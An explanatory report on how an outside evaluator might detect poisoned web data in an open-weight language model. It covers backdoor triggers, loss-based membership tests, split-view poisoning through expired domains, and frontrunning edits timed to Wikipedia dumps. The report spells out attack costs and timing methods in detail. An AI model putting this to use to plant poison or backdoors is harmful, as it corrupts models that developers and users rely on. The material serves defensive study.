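# Detecting poisoned web data from a model's released weights

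## What an outside evaluator holds and can ask

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developer first trains it on the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web. Strangers write much of that text, and some of them may intend models to train on it. Poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A planted page is a page that someone wrote or altered so that models would train on it.

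An outside evaluator who suspects poisoning usually can't search the training corpus, as the developer could, because most developers who publish a model don't publish its data. The evaluator might be an academic, a public institute or a firm that wants to build a product on the model. "Weights alone" means that the developer discloses nothing about the data, but the evaluator may still run the model and consult the public web.

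### How a web page becomes training text

Web data collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and stores whatever each server returns. One of the main sources is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of pages. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, developers then add more selective material such as code repositories and digitised books. A crawl snapshot is a dated copy of many web pages, such as one Common Crawl release or one Wikipedia dump. An attacker can exploit the timing of data collection in two ways. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a listed web address serves after someone has indexed a dataset and before others download it, for instance by buying an expired domain. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if a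 moderator soon reverts it.

Curation then turns the crawl into a training corpus. Text extraction strips out menus and code, filtering drops pages that look useless or harmful, and deduplication removes copies. Practice varies a good deal. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that blocking known risky sites is common but not standardised. They also criticise model cards, the short documents that accompany releases, for often omitting how much data the developer filtered. An evaluator who finds a planted page in a public snapshot therefore knows only that the page could have reached the model.

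A tokenizer cuts the surviving text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. The result is the base model, which continues text but has not been tuned to follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models. The developers tuned separate copies of the base model for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, and afterwards trained a single model to imitate them all. Each of these steps changes the parameters again, and any effect of a planted page may fade or persist.

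### With and without a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. Suppose someone plants web pages in which a nonsense string always comes before insecure code. A model that has learned the pattern writes insecure code when a user types the string and normal code otherwise. Routine testing will almost certainly miss this, but anyone who finds the string can run the same request with and without it and compare the outputs.

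A planted false claim needs no such trigger. If the pages state that some food supplement cures migraine, and the model picks this up, then everyone who asks about the supplement may get the false answer. An evaluator who asks about it can find the behaviour easily, but it is hard to tell apart from an ordinary mistake, because the web is full of errors that nobody planted and a model can repeat those too. One could call the supplement's name a trigger, but a trigger usually has no natural connection to the behaviour it switches on, whereas a false claim is a wrong answer to the question asked.

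### What a release contains

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set a slightly stricter standard that requires the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read its whole probability distribution. In practice, that means a set of parameter files, a tokenizer, and a configuration file that specifies details such as the number of layers.

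Some developers also publish the base model. DeepSeek, for example, offers both V4-Flash-Base and the finished V4-Flash for download. The base model is useful to an evaluator because it hasn't gone through the post-training that could cover up traces of web text. Comparing the two sets of weights also shows what post-training changed.

Ergo, a coding model that Amazon released in December 2026, comes in three numerical precisions, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. The smallest version needs at least four GB300 processors and the largest needs sixteen. Michaelov and colleagues list parameter rounding, hardware and software versions among the things that can alter a model's behaviour, so an evaluator should record exactly which files produced a result.

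These releases include very little information about training data. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) divides the pretraining data into public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties, but lists no sites or crawl dates. The technical report gives the volume as 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for the larger V4-Pro. NVIDIA's card for V4-Pro lists training data collection as "Undisclosed". International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* reports that Amazon has released neither the training data nor the code for Ergo.

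Developers of open-weight models usually publish little about their pretraining data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents behind 41 model entries against 24 pretraining criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a checklist that Stanford researchers maintain. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than ten. Of those 27, 23 gave the size of the corpus, but only five met the criterion on how the developer acquired the data, and none met the one on composition by domain. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first models to 3 for V4-Flash. The sample is not random, and documents can fall short of a criterion and still contain something useful. A language model did the first round of coding, and both authors then checked every entry.

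OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data and the training code, met 17 criteria. An evaluator has less need of indirect tests on such a model. It is mainly useful here for measuring how often those tests are wrong, because researchers can check each result against the corpus.

### What the weights permit

With a hosted service, an evaluator can't be sure what produced an answer. Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems. The provider may change the model without notice; on a benchmark of recognising prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of the same OpenAI models differed by up to 60%. The answer may come partly from hidden instructions, filters or web search rather than the model. The service also usually returns only text, while many questions require the probabilities behind it. Downloading the weights removes the first two problems and much of the third. This helps a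 lot in looking for poison, because an output filter could easily hide a backdoor that is still in the parameters.

The evaluator can do five kinds of thing with the files:

- Read token probabilities for any text. To use an example from Michaelov and colleagues: a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something, and one can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would never generate either word.
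- Generate text, as much as the hardware allows, from any starting point.
- Record activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes an input.
- Compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if one nudged each parameter, or each part of the input.
- Inspect the parameters directly, and compare them with those of a related model.

The evaluator has no training corpus to search and no record of the order in which the model was trained on the text. That order matters because later text may leave stronger traces than earlier text. The most serious gap is the lack of a clean twin, meaning a model that the same developer trained in the same way but without the suspect pages. Training one would mean repeating a run over some 30 trillion tokens, with data that the evaluator doesn't have.

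Michaelov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in general terms. They find that open weights are enough to measure what a model does and to compare models. They argue that answering questions about the effect of training data often requires some combination of the data, gradients and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. Repeated training runs from different random starting points would allow stronger conclusions. An outsider can compute gradients only from the finished model, and these only partly substitute for the gradients from when the model trained on a given page.

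### Loss

Most tests of whether a model trained on a text start from its loss on that text: the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens. For n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ],

where each p is the probability of the actual token given everything before it. Take the words "The island's last ferry" and the continuation "leaves at 9 pm", and assume that each of the four pieces is one token.

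| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| leaves | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| pm | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The four values add up to 5.52, so the loss is 1.38. Nearly all of the useful information is in the value for "9", because a model trained on English text but not on this ferry's timetable has little basis for predicting the hour. If a second model was trained on the timetable and gives "9" a probability of 0.40, the value for that token drops to 0.92 and the loss to 0.86.

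A low loss on a page doesn't by itself show that the model trained on it, because any competent model gives clichés and boilerplate a low loss. The evaluator needs to know what the loss would have been without the page. There is no copy of the model trained without it, so the evaluator has to estimate that loss with a second model, called a reference model. Another company's model is an awkward substitute because it may well have trained on the same crawl, including the planted page. Its tokenizer may also differ, in which case losses per token aren't comparable. Developers avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes. According to Mint, Amazon reports a loss of 0.1559 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per byte on unseen code for Ergo's base model, against 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese competitor. A loss of 0.1559 corresponds to a typical probability of about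 0.86 for each byte.

### Five questions

"Is this model poisoned?" covers several questions, which run roughly from easier to harder. Evidence that answers one may not help answer the next.

1. Did the developer train on this page? The evaluator has the exact text, and a lookup in the corpus would settle the matter. Without one, there is membership inference, a test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, which often relies on an unexpectedly low loss. There is also extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce text it was trained on. A long word-for-word reproduction of a passage that exists nowhere else is about as good as evidence from weights gets. If forty other sites carry the passage, it could have come from any of them.

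2. Did this site contribute? The evidence here would be a difference, pooled over many pages, between what the site served before the model's training and comparable text that the model can't have trained on, such as pages from a later date. Pooling strengthens a weak signal, so this may sometimes be easier than judging a single page. But other sites quote and mirror text, and a positive answer leaves open whether the crawler stored the planted version of a page or an innocent one.

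3. Does the model have a backdoor? Now there may be no suspect text at all. Good evidence would be an input that produces behaviour which neither similar inputs nor similar models would lead one to expect, or an anomaly in the activations or parameters that clean models lack. Absence is far harder to establish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token strings, and a trigger needn't be a string of tokens in the first place; it could be a topic or a style of writing.

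4. What is the trigger? The evaluator would want to see repeatable switching: the behaviour appears when the feature is added and stops when it is taken away. Near variants need testing too, because a search can turn up an input that happens to set off the behaviour without being the one that the attacker chose.

5. Did a planted page cause it? The clean twin would answer this one. If the behaviour vanished when the developer retrained without the page, and did so over several runs, the case would be strong. Even a confirmed trigger doesn't lead back to the web by itself. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. It may have come from post-training data, or from somebody who altered the files afterwards. From outside, the best case would be circumstantial: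 an archived page that pairs the trigger with the behaviour, a date early enough for the training run, signs that the developer trained on the page, and no likelier source.

### True positives, false positives and AUC

A test for any of these questions usually produces a score, and the evaluator has to choose a threshold above which to flag a case. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags.

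Suppose three pages the developer trained on have losses of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, and three pages it did not train on have losses of 2.1, 2.8 and 3.4. Flagging every page with a loss below 2.5 catches two of the three training pages and wrongly flags one of the others. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 reduces the false positive rate to zero but catches only one training page.

AUC, short for area under the curve, summarises a test's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the test ranks a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half. The example has nine possible pairs of a real case and a clean one, and the real case has the lower loss in six, so the AUC is 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

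Researchers often report AUC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But AUC can mislead an evaluator, since a test with a good AUC may still catch very few real cases at an acceptable false positive rate. Suppose the evaluator has a list of 10,000 suspect pages, 100 of which the developer trained on, and a test that catches 20% of real cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The test will flag about 20 pages correctly and 99 wrongly.

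## How expired domains and crawl timing let planted text in

To list suspect pages, an evaluator needs to know when each page could have changed and when it was collected. Putting text on the web is easier than making sure it's there at the moment of collection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways to do the latter. They assumed an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge, who can change what a few web addresses return but can't change the dataset's own files. They didn't alter any public dataset or edit Wikipedia, so their figures describe possible attacks, not ones that took place.

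### Buying a listed domain

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the content itself. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the nonprofit's image datasets are lists of image addresses, each with the descriptive text that a web page attached to the image. LAION downloaded the images once to score how well each matched its text, then discarded them. Anyone who wants to train on the datasets has to download the images again.

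The maintainer therefore sees the content on one date and the user on another, possibly years later. Split-view poisoning exploits that gap, and the easiest way is to wait for a domain to lapse. If the owner stops paying for it, somebody else can register the name and decide what the server returns at every old address. They can replace a picture with anything, while the dataset's list keeps the original caption. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, as long as they keep the domain registered.

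To measure how much of this was possible, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which of the expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, and left out those that a speculator already owned. They later added three datasets from 2023. Some of the results:

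| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones aren't safe either. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its developers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, long enough for some of the domains they collected early on to expire.

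At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M. To test whether so small a share could matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it that matches pictures with text. With 1,000 replaced images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe in over 90% of cases. These results are for image models and don't show how many documents it takes to affect a language model.

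An attack on an old list also needs people who still download it. The researchers bought six domains from each of the ten datasets, the three that hosted the most images and three at random, and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions:

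- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses that the researchers controlled, with at least one from each of the six domains.
- At least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for addresses in that dataset.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, these conditions cut 2,401 IP addresses to 64. Many of the remaining visitors also requested URLs in the same order as the dataset's list. That order is random, so it's hard to explain the match unless they were downloading the dataset. LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned across all the datasets, although they give the period for that figure as six months, not twelve. Their servers answered every image request with "not found".

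The publication date of an address list is weak evidence of what a model trained on. Two developers who used the same list may have received different content. The relevant period is from the day the maintainer indexed an address to the day the developer downloaded its content, and developers rarely disclose the download date.

### Hashes and their cost

A maintainer can let downloaders detect later changes by publishing a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file does. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards any file that doesn't match. This keeps out content that an attacker swapped in after the maintainer computed the hash, but not text that was already planted when the maintainer first saw the page.

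Harmless files change too, because websites resize, recompress or watermark pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Requiring an exact match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, tolerate small changes to a picture. But an attacker can design a picture that produces the expected perceptual hash, so they offer little protection against deliberate poisoning.

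After hearing from the researchers, maintainers added cryptographic hashes to six of the ten datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests they logged. LAION-400M's hashes are optional because, as Carlini and colleagues told reviewers, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Nobody had saved that dataset's original image files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download and can't reveal images swapped before then.

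Multimodal C4, RefinedWeb and OBELICS all came out after the first version of the paper, but none of them adopted the practice of providing cryptographic hashes for images.

### Address lists and archived text

The 0.24% for Falcon RefinedWeb is almost certainly not the share of its text that an attacker could have rewritten. The developers of the Falcon language models made this text corpus from Common Crawl. Its public version contains the cleaned text of 968 million web pages and the addresses of any pictures on them. Carlini and colleagues list its size as 276 million in their table, which is far too low for a count of pages.

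The 0.24% is most likely the share of RefinedWeb's linked images that were on expired domains, because the table gives the sizes of two neighbouring datasets in images. *OBELICS* describes a dataset with 353 million images from 141 million web pages, and the table gives its size as 353 million. The entry for Multimodal C4 is 375 million, which matches the number of images in the version used, not its 77.7 million documents. Someone who bought one of the expired domains could change a picture that a user downloads later, but not the text, which is already in the file.

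Common Crawl's archived copies don't change when a website does, so buying an expired domain affects only later snapshots. If the crawler returns, it stores the new owner's page, and it may do so in every crawl while the attacker keeps the domain. The new owner can also add links to other sites, which the crawler may follow, so planted pages may turn up at addresses that never belonged to the original site. New addresses don't stand out much, since 1.3 billion of the 3.15 billion pages in the September and October 2022 crawl were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

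Suppose a gardening site lapses in January 2024 and an attacker buys the domain in March. Three developers then train models on text from the web:

- One uses Common Crawl snapshots up to December 2023. The model can only have trained on the original gardening pages.
- Another uses snapshots up to June 2024. If the crawler visited between March and June, the planted pages may be in the training data.
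- The last uses a list of addresses from 2022 and downloads the pages in 2025. Every page from this site is now whatever the attacker serves, even though the list is older than the attack.

An evaluator who knows which developer made the model can rule pages in or out by date, but this is much harder when the training data is undisclosed. The web data behind DeepSeek's V4, for instance, could come from Common Crawl, the company's own crawler or both. If the company ran its own crawler, the text it collected depends on the date of that crawl, and a public snapshot shows only what the site served to a different visitor at around the same time.

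Hashes don't solve the problem for Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted original to compare a page with, no moderator who looks for malicious changes, and no limit on how much a page can legitimately change between visits. They suggest that users could trust content only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. They leave open how that would work for a text corpus. This rule might also discard a lot of useful text, since plenty of good information appears on only one site.

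Common Crawl was still storing deliberately corrupted pages in 2026. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online opposition to AI, examined web addresses that people had set up to feed bad data to AI crawlers. It found 704 captures from these addresses, with 564 distinct documents, in the six monthly crawls from January to June. These counts don't measure how common split-view poisoning is, because the owners hadn't necessarily bought expired domains.

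An evaluator has to open the archived copy of a page to see whether it contains poison. According to the study, some of the tools generate new text for every request, so visiting the page today won't show what the crawler received, and searching for a known passage won't find the archived text. A domain can also appear in the index without any of its poison having been stored. Five further addresses yielded no poison. One of them returned only messages that the crawler was making too many requests, and another built its page in the browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without its content.

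### Predicting when Wikipedia is copied

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but other editors undo most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone when someone collects the text. Wikipedia doesn't let crawlers scrape its live site and instead publishes dumps of the whole encyclopedia for download. A dump keeps the version of each article that was current when it was copied. For frontrunning poisoning to work, the attacker has to know when the article will be copied.

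Carlini and colleagues studied the dumps of English Wikipedia in 2022, which began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying a block of articles one at a time in order of ID number. The whole process took nearly a day, so two articles in the same dump could be copied many hours apart, and an attacker who knew only the starting time would often mistime an edit.

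But each program worked at much the same pace from one dump to the next. If it reached an article nine hours after the start last time, it would probably take about nine hours again:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here tᵢ is the time the program will copy article i, t₀ is the start of the coming dump, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous dump. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes live progress reports, so both starting times are public. The time the program last copied the article isn't public, so the attacker has to work it out from edits.

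Suppose the previous dump started at midnight on 1 June. The last edit it includes to the target article is from 28 May, and the first it misses is from 4 June, which leaves a gap of a week. The program copied articles in order, so edits to other articles can narrow the gap. If the dump includes an edit from 9:10 on 1 June to an article earlier in the sequence, the program copied the target article after 9:10. If the dump is missing an edit from 9:50 that day to an article later in the sequence, the program copied the target article before 9:50. It therefore copied the target article roughly nine and a half hours after the start. If the next dump starts at 2:00 on 20 June, the attacker should expect the program to copy the article at about 11:30.

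The researchers fitted a straight line through these intervals for each program to estimate when it copied each article. On average, the estimate was 27 minutes from the further end of the interval. Predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed in the same way, and tended to be a little late because dumps had been getting slightly faster. Combining the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the true copying time on average.

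### How many edits would survive

An hour is useful only if the edit lasts that long. To measure how quickly editors revert changes, Carlini and colleagues searched all English Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments containing words that editors commonly use when reverting. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. About 35% of reverts took more than 30 minutes, and about 32% more than an hour.

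The attacker has to balance two risks. If the edit comes too early, somebody may revert it before the program copies the article. If it comes too late, the program has already gone past. The researchers estimated the share of successful edits as

A(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ) × (1 − lᵢ),

where N is the number of articles and a is an adjustment that moves every edit a fixed amount earlier or later than the predicted time. For article i, lᵢ is 1 if the edit is too late and 0 if it isn't, and rᵢ is the chance that an editor reverts it before the program copies the article. With four articles, two late edits, and revert chances of 0.7 and 0.5 for the other two, the result would be (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.5)/4, or 20%.

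For English Wikipedia, the best value of a gave 6.5%. This is much lower than the 32% of reverts that take over an hour, mainly because the researchers made cautious assumptions about timing. They knew only an interval for when the program copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the interval began and was still there when it ended.

They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of these languages, Wikipedia was easier to poison than in English. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. The lowest figures may be partly due to the cautious method, which counts most attempts as failures on a Wikipedia with few edits because the intervals are wide. Training sets in other languages also often rely more on Wikipedia,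 so the same number of bad edits could make up more of the text.

The 6.5% is too high as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone could poison. As the researchers acknowledge, edit limits and IP bans would stop an attacker long before that point. They also chose the best adjustment after seeing the results. But they allowed only one attempt per article. Someone targeting a single article could repeat the edit each time it was removed, and would probably have a much better than 6.5% chance of success.

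The public record of such an edit matters more to an evaluator than the exact percentage. Wikipedia lists the time of every edit. A suspicious edit appears shortly before the dump program reaches the article, is still in the dump, and disappears from the live page soon afterwards. Ordinary vandalism will sometimes fit this pattern by accident, so one case is weak evidence, but several well-timed edits on the same subject would be worth a closer look.

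### Random order and delayed release

Frontrunning works because the attacker's edit has to stay up for only a short time. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order, the attacker would have to keep the edit in place for the whole dump, since the article could be copied at any moment. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. They calculated that if the dump took 24 hours, a random order would protect 1 − 2.5/24 of articles, or about 90%, from an edit made at an arbitrary time. This assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account.

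The more thorough option is to hold the copied text for a while before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In the English data, editors caught about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would reduce the share of vandalism that gets through from 50% to 10%. Only these corrections should be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to insert or remove text.

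Neither measure helps much against a false statement that nobody notices. Less active articles and languages with few moderators would also get less protection, because corrections there take longer. A Wikimedia Foundation analysis of all its projects found that 35.4% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit they undid. That figure is a poor measure of vandalism, though. The highest rates were in Wiktionary, the foundation's dictionary project, probably because editors undid automated edits in bulk months or years later.

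### Wikimedia's changes by 2026

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The Wikimedia Foundation has since changed how it produces dumps, but apparently for other reasons. According to its announcement, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), it stopped the mid-month dump in January 2026 and began to publish files from a new system alongside the old ones. The foundation cites greater stability as the reason to prefer the new files, and the announcement mentions neither a random order nor a waiting period.

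An attacker now gets one chance a month instead of two. But a successful edit stays in the latest dump for longer, so it isn't obvious that the change makes frontrunning less of a problem.

The new files may require a different kind of prediction. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, they come from a central table of Wikipedia's content, which the Foundation says is updated daily. An article's position in a day-long queue may no longer matter. If all articles in an export share a single cut-off time, an attacker would have only that time to predict, which would be easier than in 2022. If the updates reach different articles at different times, the attack could be harder. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurements on the new system.

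The old system still exists. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old text files as deprecated and recommends the new ones, but a developer clarified in the January discussion that this applies to the files with all pages and their full history. The foundation had no plan to remove pages-articles, the file with the current text of articles, from the old system. That file is the natural choice for anyone who wants Wikipedia as training text. Unless Wikimedia has changed the copying order without announcing it, the 2022 method may still work on it.

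Some developers will get Wikipedia's text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, instead of the monthly dump. It offers English and French Wikipedia as a ready-made dataset for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026, and sells access to regular snapshots. These copies have their own collection times. In April 2026 it also added a revert-risk rating to its feeds for Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. A developer could use such ratings to leave out doubtful edits without waiting for an editor to revert them. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the monthly dump alone whether a model trained on Wikipedia saw a bad edit.

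## Listing suspect pages from public archives

Most tests for planted text require a candidate text. An evaluator without one can look for candidates in Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and Wikipedia, which all keep dated copies of pages. The goal is a list of pages that changed suspiciously before the developer finished collecting data, with the exact wording before and after each change.

### Choosing the snapshots

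Knowing the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data, helps because a page planted later can't have affected the model. Developers often state the cutoff in the model card. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, it is December 2023. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), that cutoff made the model unsuitable for testing the effect of a Russian propaganda network that published most of its articles after that date. DFRLab is the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

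The EU's AI Act may supply more detail. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and open-weight releases aren't exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for several things that would help an evaluator:

- The month in which the developer last collected training data.
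- The name of every large public dataset, with a link. Common Crawl snapshots belong here. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text.
- For the developer's own crawling, the names of the crawlers, the months when they ran, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The domain list is of limited use. It covers only what the developer crawled, so a site that reached the model through Common Crawl may not appear on it, and a small planted site could easily fall outside the top 10%. The European Commission also recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used protected works from a particular domain. Compliance is voluntary, but the former owner of an expired domain might have grounds to ask.

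So far, the summaries rarely give enough detail to identify a snapshot. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports that most developers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none listed the websites they crawled. The lab's later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently should have one but don't. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, received an A and an A+. Developers may become more forthcoming, since enforcement only began in August 2026 and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

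If a developer names Common Crawl without a version, the evaluator has to consider every snapshot up to the cutoff. Pages that the crawler stored repeatedly then deserve more attention. Suppose the developer picked 30 out of 96 snapshots at random. A page in only one of the 96 would have a 31% chance of being in the developer's raw data. For a page in five of them, the chance would be

1 − (66/96 × 65/95 × 64/94 × 63/93 × 62/92) ≈ 85%.

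Developers don't choose at random, of course, and curation then removes most of the pages.

### Finding domains that changed hands

Common Crawl is too large to read, so the evaluator needs a way to pick out domains. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides domain-level statistics for 96 snapshots, which should let the evaluator spot a site that vanished for a few months and came back, or one that suddenly grew. It also provides the web addresses in three training corpora made from Common Crawl (C4, Falcon RefinedWeb and CulturaX), so the evaluator can check whether pages from a suspect site got through three different sets of filters.

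A jump in the statistics may come from the crawler rather than the site. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) points out that Common Crawl is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and that its pages are chosen by an almost entirely automated process. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) also warns that anyone tracking changes over time has to deal with differences between crawls.

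The next step is to check the registration record, also known as a whois record, which gives the date when someone last registered the domain. Take the gardening site that lapsed in January 2024. The evidence might look like this:

| Date | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Common Crawl | The page gives advice on pruning roses |
| March 2024 | Registration record | Someone registered the domain |
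| May 2024 | Common Crawl | The same address claims that a supplement cures migraine |

A new domain registration date between two captures with different text is a good reason to read the page. It doesn't prove an attack, because domains change hands for many ordinary reasons and the new owner might have changed the text to sell supplements. If the domain changed hands twice, the record may also not show the earlier sale.

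Carlini and colleagues used the same two signals to look for real attacks on image datasets. They searched for domains that had a new owner and no longer served the original images. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, and they checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. Only one domain had a new owner and served visibly different pictures. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing cryptographic hashes turned up two more domains, but both still had their old owners. Their domain records had lapsed for a while, and the owners had re-encoded the images.

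LAION-400M had no saved originals, so the researchers downloaded its images in April and August 2022 and compared their embeddings (lists of numbers a model computes from each picture) with those from the original release. By August, 183 million of the roughly 408 million images had changed by this measure, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

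The search suggests that nobody was attacking these datasets on a large scale in 2022. It is much weaker evidence against small attacks, because the researchers inspected only about 0.1% of the LAION-400M domains with changed images. An attack the size of their own experiment, with 1,000 replaced images, could have used only domains that nobody inspected. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent search on a text corpus, which would probably be even harder because web pages change all the time.

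### Finding reverted edits in Wikipedia dumps

Wikipedia is easier to search because it keeps a public history of every article. For each article in a dump, the evaluator can look up what happened to that version afterwards:

1. Note the version number in the dump.
2. Find the next edit in the article's history.
3. Keep the article if that edit restored an earlier version, or if the editor's comment contains a word such as "revert".
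4. Read the text that the editor removed.

Most edits on the list will be jokes, insults and honest mistakes. The evaluator can rank an edit higher if its timing fits frontrunning or the same account made similar edits elsewhere.

This search won't find false text that editors never removed. Searching for links to known propaganda sites can find some of it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link isn't poison in itself, and text extraction would normally remove it, but the sentence that cites it may remain. Some editors may also have cited a Pravda page only to criticise it.

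### Retrieving and saving both versions

Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it has stored, called the URL Index (recently renamed from the Columnar Index). For each capture, the index lists the archive file that contains the page, the page's position in that file and its length, so an evaluator can download a single page instead of a whole crawl. The June 2026 crawl alone contains 2.10 billion pages and about 355 tebibytes of uncompressed data.

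*ReGKG-2025* (2026) is a useful example of how to list archived pages, although it is not about poisoning. To fill a gap of about three weeks in GDELT, a database of world news, the researchers searched the indexes of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for selected news sites. They searched 704 station addresses on iheart.com, a radio company's site, separately because pages from the main site could have crowded out the local stations. They then merged repeated captures of the same page. An evaluator looking for planted text should keep those repeats, since the evidence is the change from one capture to the next.

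The search box on Common Crawl's website isn't a reliable substitute for the index. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the journalist Alex Reisner found that the search box wrongly showed "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains. One was nytimes.com, which appears in most of the crawls from 2013 to 2022.

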